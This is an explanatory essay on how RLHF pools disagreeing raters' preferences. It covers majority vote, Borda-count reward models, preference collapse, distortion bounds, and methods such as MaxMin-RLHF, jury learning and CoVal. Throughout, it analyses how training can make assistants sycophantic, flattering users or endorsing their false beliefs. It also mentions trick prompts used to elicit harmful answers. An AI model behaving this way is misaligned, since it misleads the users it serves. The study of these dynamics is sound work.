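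The less consistent half also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a bias that unreliable raters introduce, but the filter could equally be removing people with a more permissive view. The researchers concede that filtering may discard valid opinions, and they haven't tested whether it produces better reward models. On this evidence, filtering the raters would make the dataset stricter, but not necessarily more truthful.

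Repeating items is a fairer way to test whether a rater really holds an unusual view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. If 55% of votes favor the flattering cover-letter review, repeats could also show whether raters are firmly split or just unsure. Firmly split raters would all repeat their choices, while unsure raters would do so only about half the time.

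But a developer shouldn't throw out everyone who fails. Someone who would choose the same answer 75% of the time has a real preference, but will make the same choice twice only 62.5% of the time. With 20 repeated items, that rate is hard to tell from guessing.

### From incentives to an assistant's manner

Wen and colleagues measured training's effect on how convincing wrong answers are, and Liu and colleagues showed that check questions can identify more accurate raters. The claim that pay and quality checks make assistants more deferential also depends on three inferences: that raters hide minority judgments to earn more, that hurried or anxious raters favour agreeable answers, and that enough of these choices survive quality control to change the model.

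An experiment could test these steps together. Researchers would randomly assign raters to a flat hourly rate, a bonus for matching colleagues or a bonus for matching known facts. Every group would see the same pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. The researchers would also ask some raters for their private opinion, with no money at stake, to see who had changed their answer for the bonus. Finally, they would train an assistant on each group's choices to see whether the pay scheme affects how often the assistant tells users they are right.

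## What happens when raters disagree

Suppose all the raters are careful and honest, and 10% of them consistently prefer blunt answers to warm ones. The developer may discard this minority's preference when combining several people's ratings of the same item. Even if the preference stays in the data, it may disappear in training, which can turn a common preference into something the model does almost every time.

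### Rules for combining ratings

Every developer who collects several ratings per item has to decide whether to keep disagreement or average it out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers handle such design questions very differently, often without giving reasons.

Under majority vote, the developer records only the answer that most raters chose. If three of five raters choose the flattering cover-letter review, the developer records the same result as if all five had chosen it.

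Averaging works on graded ratings. Suppose the same three raters score the flattering review one point better than the critical one, and the other two score it three points worse. The average is −0.6, so the critical review wins. Averaging can let a minority with strong feelings prevail, but it also gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates.

A developer can instead keep only the items on which all raters agree, which removes this one, or keep every rating as a separate training example, which gives the flattering review three wins and two losses.

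The table shows how these rules affect a minority that always chooses the blunt answer while everyone else always chooses the warm one. Five raters, drawn at random from a large pool, judge each pair.

| Rule | Wins for the blunt answer, 10% minority | Items kept | Wins for the blunt answer, 45% minority | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 10% | All | 45% | All |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | All | 41% | All |
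| Keep only unanimous items | 0.002% | 59% | 27% | 7% |

Majority voting exaggerates raters' preferences in the labels, much as stronger optimisation exaggerates them in the model. If 90% of raters prefer one answer to another, majority voting raises the implied score difference from 2.2 to 4.8, so even mild training will almost eliminate blunt answers. Keeping only items on which all raters agree does more damage, which is hard to notice because the remaining data looks very reliable.

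If only one rater judges each comparison, as was mostly the case for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the developer doesn't need a rule for combining labels. But the reward model still has to fit all the raters' choices with a single set of scores.

### How often raters disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings behind MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair of answers as divided if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had a strong preference. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement, so people who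 trained on it saw less disagreement than there was among the raters.

The researchers then read samples of pairs on which raters disagreed and assigned one or more causes to each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and formatting in 20% and 32%. In about a fifth of each sample, the prompt was open to more than one reading. Errors in an answer played a part in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement seems to come from taste or interpretation, not carelessness. But the raters did not explain their choices, so the researchers had to guess at the causes, and they agreed only moderately with one another.

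Some of the pairs that raters disagreed on concern deference directly. In one MultiPref example, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer tells the user that the assumption is wrong, and the other gently says that all people are capable of both privilege and oppression. Disagreements over two ways of declining or correcting a request made up 20% of the MultiPref sample.

When raters split evenly between two answers, a reward model should in theory give both answers similar scores. To test this, the researchers trained reward models with 8 billion parameters and checked whether pairs that divided raters had smaller score gaps than pairs on which raters agreed. A divided pair had the smaller gap in 44% to 49% of comparisons, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, whether the models learned from combined labels or from every individual rating. Two much larger reward models did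 no better.

A likely reason is that a reward model has to score new pairs by features such as length and tone, which may not show whether raters will disagree about a particular pair. Training on every MultiPref rating made the model less confident in general. On pairs where raters agreed, its average predicted win rate for the chosen answer fell from 79% to 67%. But its predictions still didn't distinguish the pairs that divided raters from the rest. When raters split 55 to 45, a real reward model may therefore favor one answer much more strongly than the Bradley–Terry formula suggests.

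An AI judge given standard judging instructions also declared a winner about as often when people disagreed (74% of MultiPref's divided pairs) as when they agreed (73%). When people disagreed about whether an assistant should comply with a request, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who replaced raters with such a judge would settle these disputes mostly in favour of doing what the user asked.

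### A reward model as an election

When raters rank answers differently, a reward model still has to produce a single ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that can be written as

Borda count of A = average, over all the other answers, of the share of raters who prefer A.

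The best-fitting scores in a Bradley–Terry model predict the correct total number of wins for each answer. If raters compare every pair equally often, a higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the answer that wins most often overall must get the highest score.

Suppose the user with the cover letter could receive warm agreement, a balanced correction or a blunt correction, and 55% of raters rank the answers in that order. The other 45% rank the balanced correction first, the blunt correction second and warm agreement last.

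| Answer | Preferred to warm | Preferred to balanced | Preferred to blunt | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agreement | — | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Balanced correction | 45% | — | 100% | 0.725 |
| Blunt correction | 45% | 0% | — | 0.225 |

The balanced correction wins, although most raters prefer warm agreement. Its fitted score is 0.53 higher than warm agreement's, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose it over warm agreement 63% of the time, but they actually do so 45% of the time.

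If the developer never shows raters the blunt answer, warm agreement beats the balanced correction 55 to 45 and scores 0.20 higher. Assuming a pressure of β = 5 in Shapira and colleagues' notation and a base policy that gives each available answer equally often, the trained assistant gives the balanced correction 93% of the time if the blunt answer was in the data and 27% of the time if it wasn't. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and none of them likes the blunt answer best. A developer who removes rude answers before raters see them could unintentionally make the assistant more deferential.

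The theorem applies only when raters compare every pair equally often, which real datasets don't guarantee. In this example, warm agreement regains the highest score if raters compare it with the balanced correction more than 4.5 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% pretended to prefer the blunt correction to the balanced one, the balanced correction's count would fall to 0.45 and warm agreement would win.

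### From 10% to almost nothing

Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer X, 10% prefer answer Y, and the base policy gives each equally often. The score difference is ln 9, or about 2.2, and after training

share of Y = 1 / (1 + 9^β).

The table compares this with a minority of 45%.

| Pressure (β) | Minority answer's share if 10% prefer it | Minority answer's share if 45% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 47% |
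| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 35% |
| 10 | Less than one in a billion | 12% |

At β = 1, the assistant gives each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. Weaker pressure leaves the minority answer more common than that share, and stronger pressure makes it less common.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. They note that without any penalty for leaving the base policy, even a 51 to 49 preference would become 100 to 0. (Their β is the size of the penalty, the inverse of the β in the table.) The collapse would occur even if the reward model's scores represented the raters perfectly.

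Xiao and colleagues show that the share of each answer matches the share of raters who prefer it only if β is 1 and the base policy gives both answers equally often. If the base policy gives Y only 1% of the time, training at β = 1 lowers that to about 0.1%, even though 10% of raters prefer Y. If it gives Y 90% of the time, the same training lowers that to 50%. A view that was rare in the text a model first learned from could therefore remain rare even if many raters hold it.

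To see how uneven base policies are in practice, the researchers had two models, with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters, write two answers to each prompt. The base models usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more even. Length may explain this, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word pieces, so longer texts usually have much lower probabilities. But the probability of a particular wording doesn't show how often a model expresses a particular view. A model could give blunt corrections half the time even if it had a million ways to phrase them and each was very improbable.

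Matching the raters' shares isn't always a good goal. Suppose 90% of users prefer a warm answer, 10% prefer a blunt one, and the assistant can't tell which a user wants. If it gives the blunt answer 10% of the time at random, 82% of users get the style they prefer (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If it always gives the warm answer, 90% do, but the same people lose out every time. And if the minority answer is a factual error, few people would want the assistant to give it 10% of the time. Preference collapse, in which the minority answer disappears, does the most harm when the minority is right or has much more at stake than the majority.

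### What comparisons can't record

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate unequal stakes with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most students a little reading, but some low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

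A comparison records which answer a rater chose but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons like these, no method can always work out which answer has the higher average benefit.

Real raters are less consistent than this proof assumes, which helps a little. Someone with a mild preference will sometimes choose the other answer, so hesitation provides a clue to the strength of a preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this clue is worth. They give each answer a benefit between 0 and 1 for each user and assume that

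P(a user prefers A to B) = sigmoid(s × (benefit of A − benefit of B)).

The number s measures how reliably choices follow benefits. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to optimisation pressure.) At s = 5, a user who gets the full benefit from A and none from B chooses A 99% of the time. If A's benefit is only 0.1 higher than B's, the user chooses A 62% of the time.

Suppose 20% of students get a benefit of 1 from an answer about the grant and nothing from the alternative, while the other 80% get 0.1 from the alternative and nothing from the answer about the grant. The average benefit is 0.20 for the answer about the grant and 0.08 for the alternative. But the share of comparisons that the answer about the grant wins is

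0.20 × 99.3% + 0.80 × 37.8% = 50%.

The reward model gives the two answers the same score, although one does two and a half times as much good. If only 15% of students needed the grant, the more beneficial answer would lose 47 to 53, even though its average benefit would still be nearly twice the other's.

Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss as distortion:

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit the trained model provides.

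They take the worst case over all possible groups of users. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. With a single comparison from each user and many possible answers, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

This is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.53 at s = 5 and 5 at s = 10. So at s = 5, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average benefit.

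When s is large, the worst-case distortion of standard RLHF and DPO is at least about twice this limit, even if nothing ties the assistant to its base policy. If the developer restricts how far the assistant can move from its base policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. This happens when raters mostly compare answers that the assistant can hardly ever give. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of accuracy on the answers the assistant must choose between. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, achieves the limit. All these figures describe specially constructed worst cases, so they don't measure how much benefit a typical assistant loses.

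More reliable raters can make it harder to tell how strongly people feel. At s = 50, the students with a mild preference almost always choose the answer they prefer, and the answer about the grant wins only 21% of comparisons instead of 50%. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that perfectly reliable comparisons can't be used to tell how strongly anyone feels. Quality checks that reward consistent choices could therefore remove some of the evidence that a minority cares more than the majority.

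Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion for each group, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons and used other people's ratings to measure how much each group would enjoy the result. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, which means that the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have pleased its members 28% more. A method that took people's groups into account reduced this to 1.08. Although the experiment used coffee rather than conversation, it shows that the loss can occur with real tastes as well as constructed ones.

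The same problem affects deference. A flattering review does most users little harm, but a few might lose a job because of it, and a comparison counts every rater's choice equally. Giving more weight to strong feelings also has risks, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Does keeping every rating help?

Ali and colleagues, who collected ratings of answers about gender, tested five ways of handling disagreement. Each of their 1,761 items had about three raters, who disagreed on 85% of the items. They trained the same seven models as before on each version of the toxicity ratings and measured how far the models' toxicity scores fell.

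| Rule | Labels available | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Use one rater per item | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | About 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that resolving it by majority vote or consensus suppresses minority perspectives. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and about six times as much as keeping only items on which all raters agreed.

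But the unanimous version had roughly one-twentieth as many labels as the full one, so its poor result could come mostly from a lack of data. A fair test would compare it with a version that used 260 items chosen at random.

Dataset size doesn't explain the whole pattern, because how the researchers combined the ratings also seems to have mattered. Averaging and majority vote both produced 1,761 labels, but averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority vote did and nearly matched the full dataset with a third as many labels.

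This difference may have nothing to do with minorities. With three raters and a five-point scale, there is often no majority, as when the ratings are "strongly agree", "agree" and "disagree". The researchers broke such ties at random. In those cases, majority vote amounts to picking one rater at random, which may be why it did hardly better than using one rater per item. Averaging uses all three ratings and gives "agree". This would make the labels more accurate even if the raters differed only through random error.

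The experiment measured toxicity, and a model can become less toxic without reflecting minority judgments any better. Nobody asked the outvoted raters whether they preferred the models trained on every rating. The results are a good reason to avoid discarding ratings, but they don't show that keeping them protects a minority.

### Who loses when judgments are pooled

A more direct test checks how well a pooled model predicts each group's choices. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers and trained one simple reward model on their combined choices. The model correctly predicted 56.2% of one group's choices but only 41.2% and 40.3% of the other two groups' choices. The paper calls the best-served group the majority, but all three groups had 20 members, so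 the result doesn't show that pooling favors larger groups. Overall accuracy was 46.9%, worse than guessing, which suggests that the model fit the whole pool poorly. Still, the experiment illustrates that pooling conflicting tastes can serve some groups worse than others even when the groups are the same size.

*MixDPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern with real people. After DPO training on PRISM and Community Alignment, a small Llama model tended to favour the chosen answers less strongly for education groups that had contributed fewer comparisons. An average over all comparisons hides this because small groups barely affect the average. This is a correlation, so those groups' preferences may also have been harder to predict for other reasons.

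The raters for HH-RLHF used two conflicting standards, judging some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. The combined model kept most of the helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness (68.2%, compared with 72.6%). Each standard supplied about half the data, but on these prompts the harmlessness judgments had much less effect when combined with the helpfulness judgments. The combined model had no information about which standard a rater had used.

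Pooling can also discard answers that most people accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), raters in Malaysia could support more than one answer to a prompt. At least two answers had majority support on 79% of the 107 prompts, but a rule that records a single winner keeps only one. The study had only 321 judgments, an average of three per prompt, so a majority could be two people. Even so, in ordinary preference data, someone who would have accepted either answer looks like someone who rejected one.

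A choice between two answers also can't record the conditions people attach to their preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that people often attach such conditions, for example by accepting a behaviour on request but not by default. The paper also argues that widespread sycophancy confirms that the majority outweighs some people's dislike of human-like or relationship-seeking assistants, but that doesn't follow, because sycophancy can have other causes, including the base policy. Cheng and colleagues found that raters on average slightly preferred answers that sounded less human, so dislike of human-like answers may not be a minority view.

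Evidence from outside preference data suggests the same conclusion but has similar limits. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset of posts that raters labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, and finds that models trained on majority labels are overconfident about the disputed posts. The paper hypothesizes that this extends to reward models. Because each post had three raters, it also can't distinguish a real difference in values from one person misreading the post. Repeating items, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would help distinguish the two.

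### When a minority judgment survives

Pooling raters' judgments erases a minority view when three conditions hold: the majority firmly prefers a different answer to the same prompts, nothing in those prompts reveals who is asking, and training pushes the model strongly toward the preferred answers. Majority vote and unanimity rules make this happen sooner. Keeping every rating preserves the minority's labels, but training can still erase the view they express.

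If prompts contain clues about the user, a model can learn to treat a minority of users differently, as Williams and colleagues' model did with 2% of its simulated users. For example, people who want blunt answers might ask for criticism in a recognisable way, and the reward model could then learn to score blunt answers highly for those prompts.

Pooling also does little harm when people disagree in a fairly similar way about every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by average benefit if each rater's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary differences in taste and attention might come close to meeting this condition. It fails when one answer divides people much more than another. For example, some users badly need a blunt correction and others hate it, while nobody minds a bland reply.

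A minority can even win, as the 45% in the Borda example did because their favourite was everyone else's second choice. A minority can also win when the majority is indifferent. Suppose 10% of raters always choose the answer that agrees with the user, and the other 90% don't care and choose at random. The agreeing answer then wins 55% of comparisons. If the base policy agrees half the time, training at β = 10 raises that to 88%.

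## Ways to keep minority judgments

To keep minority judgments from being lost when ratings are pooled, researchers have tried changing the reward model, whose ratings count, the training goal, or what the assistant knows about its user. Some of these changes could also make an assistant more deferential.

### Predicting a spread of scores

In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, the reward model predicts a range of scores that different raters might give an answer, instead of a single score. One version predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, so that

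P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If A averages 1, B averages 0 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of comparisons. A second version predicts the probability of each score on a fixed scale.

A wide range is a sign that raters may be using different standards. The researchers calculated r² for a whole dataset, which is the share of the variation in scores that the prompt and answer explain. The first version had an r² of 0.89 on HH-RLHF's helpfulness judgments and 0.77 on its harmlessness judgments, but only 0.53 on the two combined. It detected the conflict without any data on which standard each rater had used.

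The researchers then scored each answer by the first percentile of its range, close to the lowest score it might receive. With this rule, the second distributional version favoured the harmful answer 13.4% of the time on their trick prompts, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary combined model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. When the researchers used its average score instead, the rate was 32.1%, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring rule.

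That rule lets whoever likes an answer least veto it. It protects a minority that an answer would harm, but it works against a minority that needs an answer others dislike. Suppose 10% of raters give a blunt correction a score of 10, the other 90% give it 0, and everyone gives a bland reply 0.5. The bland reply scores higher at the first percentile, even though the blunt correction has the higher average.

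The predicted ranges are also hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't show how large a spread really is. Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which record whether it passes a low and a high quality threshold. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of passing thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, then

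σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁.

With thresholds of 0 and 1, an answer that passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passed the lower threshold only 69% of the time, the average would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be 2.

Fang and colleagues report better reward models and assistants on four datasets where raters disagreed. Their method needs extra labels, which they took from other reward models and AI judges instead of people. This is a weakness, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that scores from such models and judges match human ratings less closely on answers that divide people.

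### Several reward models that vote

A developer can also train several reward models and give each a weighted vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training them so that their votes split the way the raters' do. If 70% of raters prefer a warm answer to a blunt one, reward models holding 70% of the voting weight should score the warm answer higher. The first model learns from the share of raters who chose each answer. Each later model learns from the errors that remain, and the researchers then readjust the weights. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which rating.

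A small set of reward models can be enough to reflect how raters split. If each of k models copied one randomly chosen rater, the average squared error in the vote shares would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error would be no more than 10 percentage points. In tests on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, sets of two to four models matched the raters' split better than any single ranking could, and adding models beyond about six helped little.

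The single ranking was a weak baseline because it has to treat a 60–40 split as 100–0, whereas an ordinary reward model can predict 60%. But the comparison reflects what happens after strong training. At β = 10 in Shapira and colleagues' notation, if the base policy gave two answers equally often, the one preferred 60–40 makes up 98% of the assistant's answers after training.

Each reward model adds a round of training and needs its own version of the assistant. The developer must then show the user several answers, let the user pick a version, or choose one at random. The method also needs several raters per item, and even three are too few to show small minorities. If 10% of a pool always disagrees with the rest, three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 73% of the time.

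Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views and still match the raters' votes fairly well. They measure extremeness by how often a model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, so a developer who removes extreme models could remove those that represent a consistent minority. For example, if 10% of raters disagree with everyone else on every pair of answers, a reward model that represents them perfectly will disagree with a random rater 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's model.

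### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets the developer decide whose judgments count. It trains a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item. The developer specifies the jury's makeup, such as six men and six women, and the system repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters and predicts their verdicts. It averages the verdicts within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

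Suppose a minority would give a comment a toxicity score of 4 and everyone else would give it 1. The jury's average score is 1.25 if the minority holds one of the 12 seats and 2.5 if it holds six. The system can also calculate the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, which shows how much the outcome depends on the developer's choice of jury.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the dataset's raters, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' judgments was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

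Jury learning requires a record of who gave each rating, and the jury can include only the kinds of people whose ratings are in the dataset. The jury's verdict is still a single score, so a minority with few seats can be outvoted. The experiment tested jury learning on classifying comments, and it doesn't show how an assistant would behave after training on a jury's verdicts.

### Training for the worst-served group

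Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, change the goal of training. Their method first sorts raters into groups by taste. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats. The developer then trains one assistant to make this quantity as large as possible:

the lowest average score in any group − β × KL(assistant ‖ base policy).

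β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the base policy. At each step, training uses the reward model of the group that the assistant currently serves worst, however small that group is.

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with opposing tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy on the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Their new method sorted every simulated rater into the correct group after four rounds.

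The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the trained assistant to the original model. The figures are averages over three experiments with different pairs of groups.

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

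MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the first row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the second group gained only about four points. Each experiment used just 50 test prompts.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested the method on small minorities and found that a group had to supply about 20% of the data before the assistant served it nearly as well as the majority, because each group's reward model learns only from that group. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model's error will be roughly ten times as large as if the group had supplied them all.

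Their alternative learns traits such as brevity or correctness from everyone's choices, and uses each group's own data only to weight those traits. The table shows how well the two methods served simulated minorities. A method given the groups' exact preferences would have scored 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared traits |
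|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | — | — | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing traits helped the smallest groups most, but MaxMin-RLHF did better in mathematics once the minority reached 15%. The researchers had designed both tasks so that the groups shared some preferences. In the film reviews, for example, both groups liked brevity. A minority that shares few preferences with the majority would probably gain less from this approach.

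Serving the worst-off group can also mean serving the people who most want flattery. Suppose 10% of users score agreement with their false beliefs as 1 and correction as 0, while everyone else does the opposite. If the assistant can't tell the groups apart and agrees with a fraction a of false beliefs, the groups' average scores are a and 1 − a. Ignoring the KL penalty, the lower of the two is highest when a is 50%, so the assistant would endorse false beliefs half the time even though only 10% of users prefer agreement. A tactful correction that both groups scored at 0.7 would be better for both, but training can find it only if the base policy sometimes produces it.

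### Learning each user's taste

A personalised reward model gives the same answer different scores for different users. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one such method, the Pluralistic Alignment Framework (PAL), which uses ideal-point models from political science. These models place people and options in the same space and assume that people prefer the options closest to them.

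On a warmth scale from 0 to 10, a user who prefers an answer at 3 to one at 8 probably has an ideal point below 5.5, the midpoint. If the same user then prefers 5 to 3, the ideal point is probably between 4 and 5.5. A few choices can therefore roughly locate a user's ideal point if the model has already learned the scale from other people. Users are inconsistent, so more choices are needed in practice.

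The developer must know which choices came from the same person. PRISM records this, but the survey notes that it is often missing. The approach is promising because Orlikowski and colleagues found that a rater's past judgments predict their tastes much better than demographics do.

Personalisation also brings back the problem with author-coupled rating. When a reward model learns from only one user, no other raters can outvote that user's misconceptions.

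### CoVal: recording reasons

All these methods infer people's standards from their choices or scores, but OpenAI researchers asked people to state their standards. In January 2026, they released a dataset that pairs prompts on contested subjects with criteria for a good answer, many of which participants wrote themselves (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*).

About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, and each saw up to 20 prompts from an imaginary user. A language model had written answers from different points of view, similar to the negatively correlated sampling used for Community Alignment. Participants ranked four of these answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this). They could also add their own criteria, which no one else rated. After language models filtered out unclear or irrelevant entries, 986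 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

The researchers released two versions. CoVal-full keeps all usable criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including those that conflict. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four of the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views in their pool.

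One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In CoVal-full, one criterion is to include relevant Islamic context, while another is to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. CoVal-core contains neither, so anyone who read only that version wouldn't know that participants disagreed about whether to include religion.

CoVal-full's scoring rule gives individual voices considerable influence. When an answer meets a criterion, it earns

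average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. Before that division, a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 is worth 10 points, while one that 16 people rated 4 on average is worth 8. This preserves lone opinions, but it also gives more weight to people who exaggerate their ratings. CoVal-core's score is the share of criteria that the answer meets.

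To check the scores, the researchers recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. On 140 of the prompts, these people ranked three answers: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet some of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful. The higher-scoring answer won slightly over 60% of individual comparisons. CoVal-full put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking, and CoVal-core put 76% in the same order. Guessing would give 50% on both measures.

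Averaging removes many individual differences, which makes the crowd's ranking easier to predict but also means that predicting it can't show whether CoVal-full protects minority judgments. A rubric that drops every minority criterion can match the crowd's ranking just as well, as CoVal-core did. A more relevant test would be how well each version predicts the choices of people whose criteria CoVal-core left out.

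The first study deliberately used answers that represented different viewpoints. The two versions matched only 61% and 58% of the crowd's ordering of those answers, even though the same participants had written or rated the criteria. The two sets of answers also differed in other ways, but the lower figures suggest that the scores are less reliable when answers differ in their values.

CoVal can record that participants want an answer to correct the user, a reason that a choice between two answers would not reveal. In another prompt, a manager says women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. CoVal-core requires the answer to challenge the stereotype and warn him about the legal risks. The participants who set these criteria were judging an answer to someone else, so they had little reason to protect his feelings.

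Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal to compare finished models, not to train one. They warn that a model trained on the scores could learn to write long answers that meet the criteria only superficially. Collecting written reasons also takes more of each participant's time than collecting choices, and the language models that clean the data may discard views they misinterpret.

### Does serving a group increase deference?

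Training a model to express a group's opinions might also teach it to agree with whoever is asking. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They adapted each model to 13 American groups, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status.

The opinions came from surveys by the Pew Research Center. For each question, the researchers had a language model write replies arguing for the different options, and marked those that argued for the group's most common answer as preferred. They adapted each model to each group in three ways, producing 156 versions: by adding a one-line description of the group to the prompt, by training the model to imitate the preferred replies, and by training it with DPO.

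DPO was the most effective method. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, it raised the rate at which a model favoured its own group's answer from 29.1% to 40.6%. However, models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training with equal amounts of data for each group roughly doubled that gap.

The researchers then measured seven kinds of sycophantic behaviour. They used 200 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault, factual questions with and without a false suggestion from the user, and questions on which the user challenged the model's first answer. None of these prompts revealed the user's group, and the models trained with DPO or imitation received no description of it either. Any change therefore came from what the model had learned about the group's opinions rather than from clues about the user.

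In the DPO versions, only three of the seven sycophancy measures differed between groups by more than chance would explain: how strongly the model validated the author of a post, how much accuracy it lost when challenged, and how often it abandoned a correct answer. All four models validated authors less than before when trained on Republicans' opinions, and three of the four validated them more when trained on Democrats' opinions. But in all four models, the versions trained on Democrats' opinions abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged.

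A single sycophancy score can hide such changes because they partly cancel out. Nine of the 52 DPO versions would look almost unchanged on average, even though each had moved by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure.

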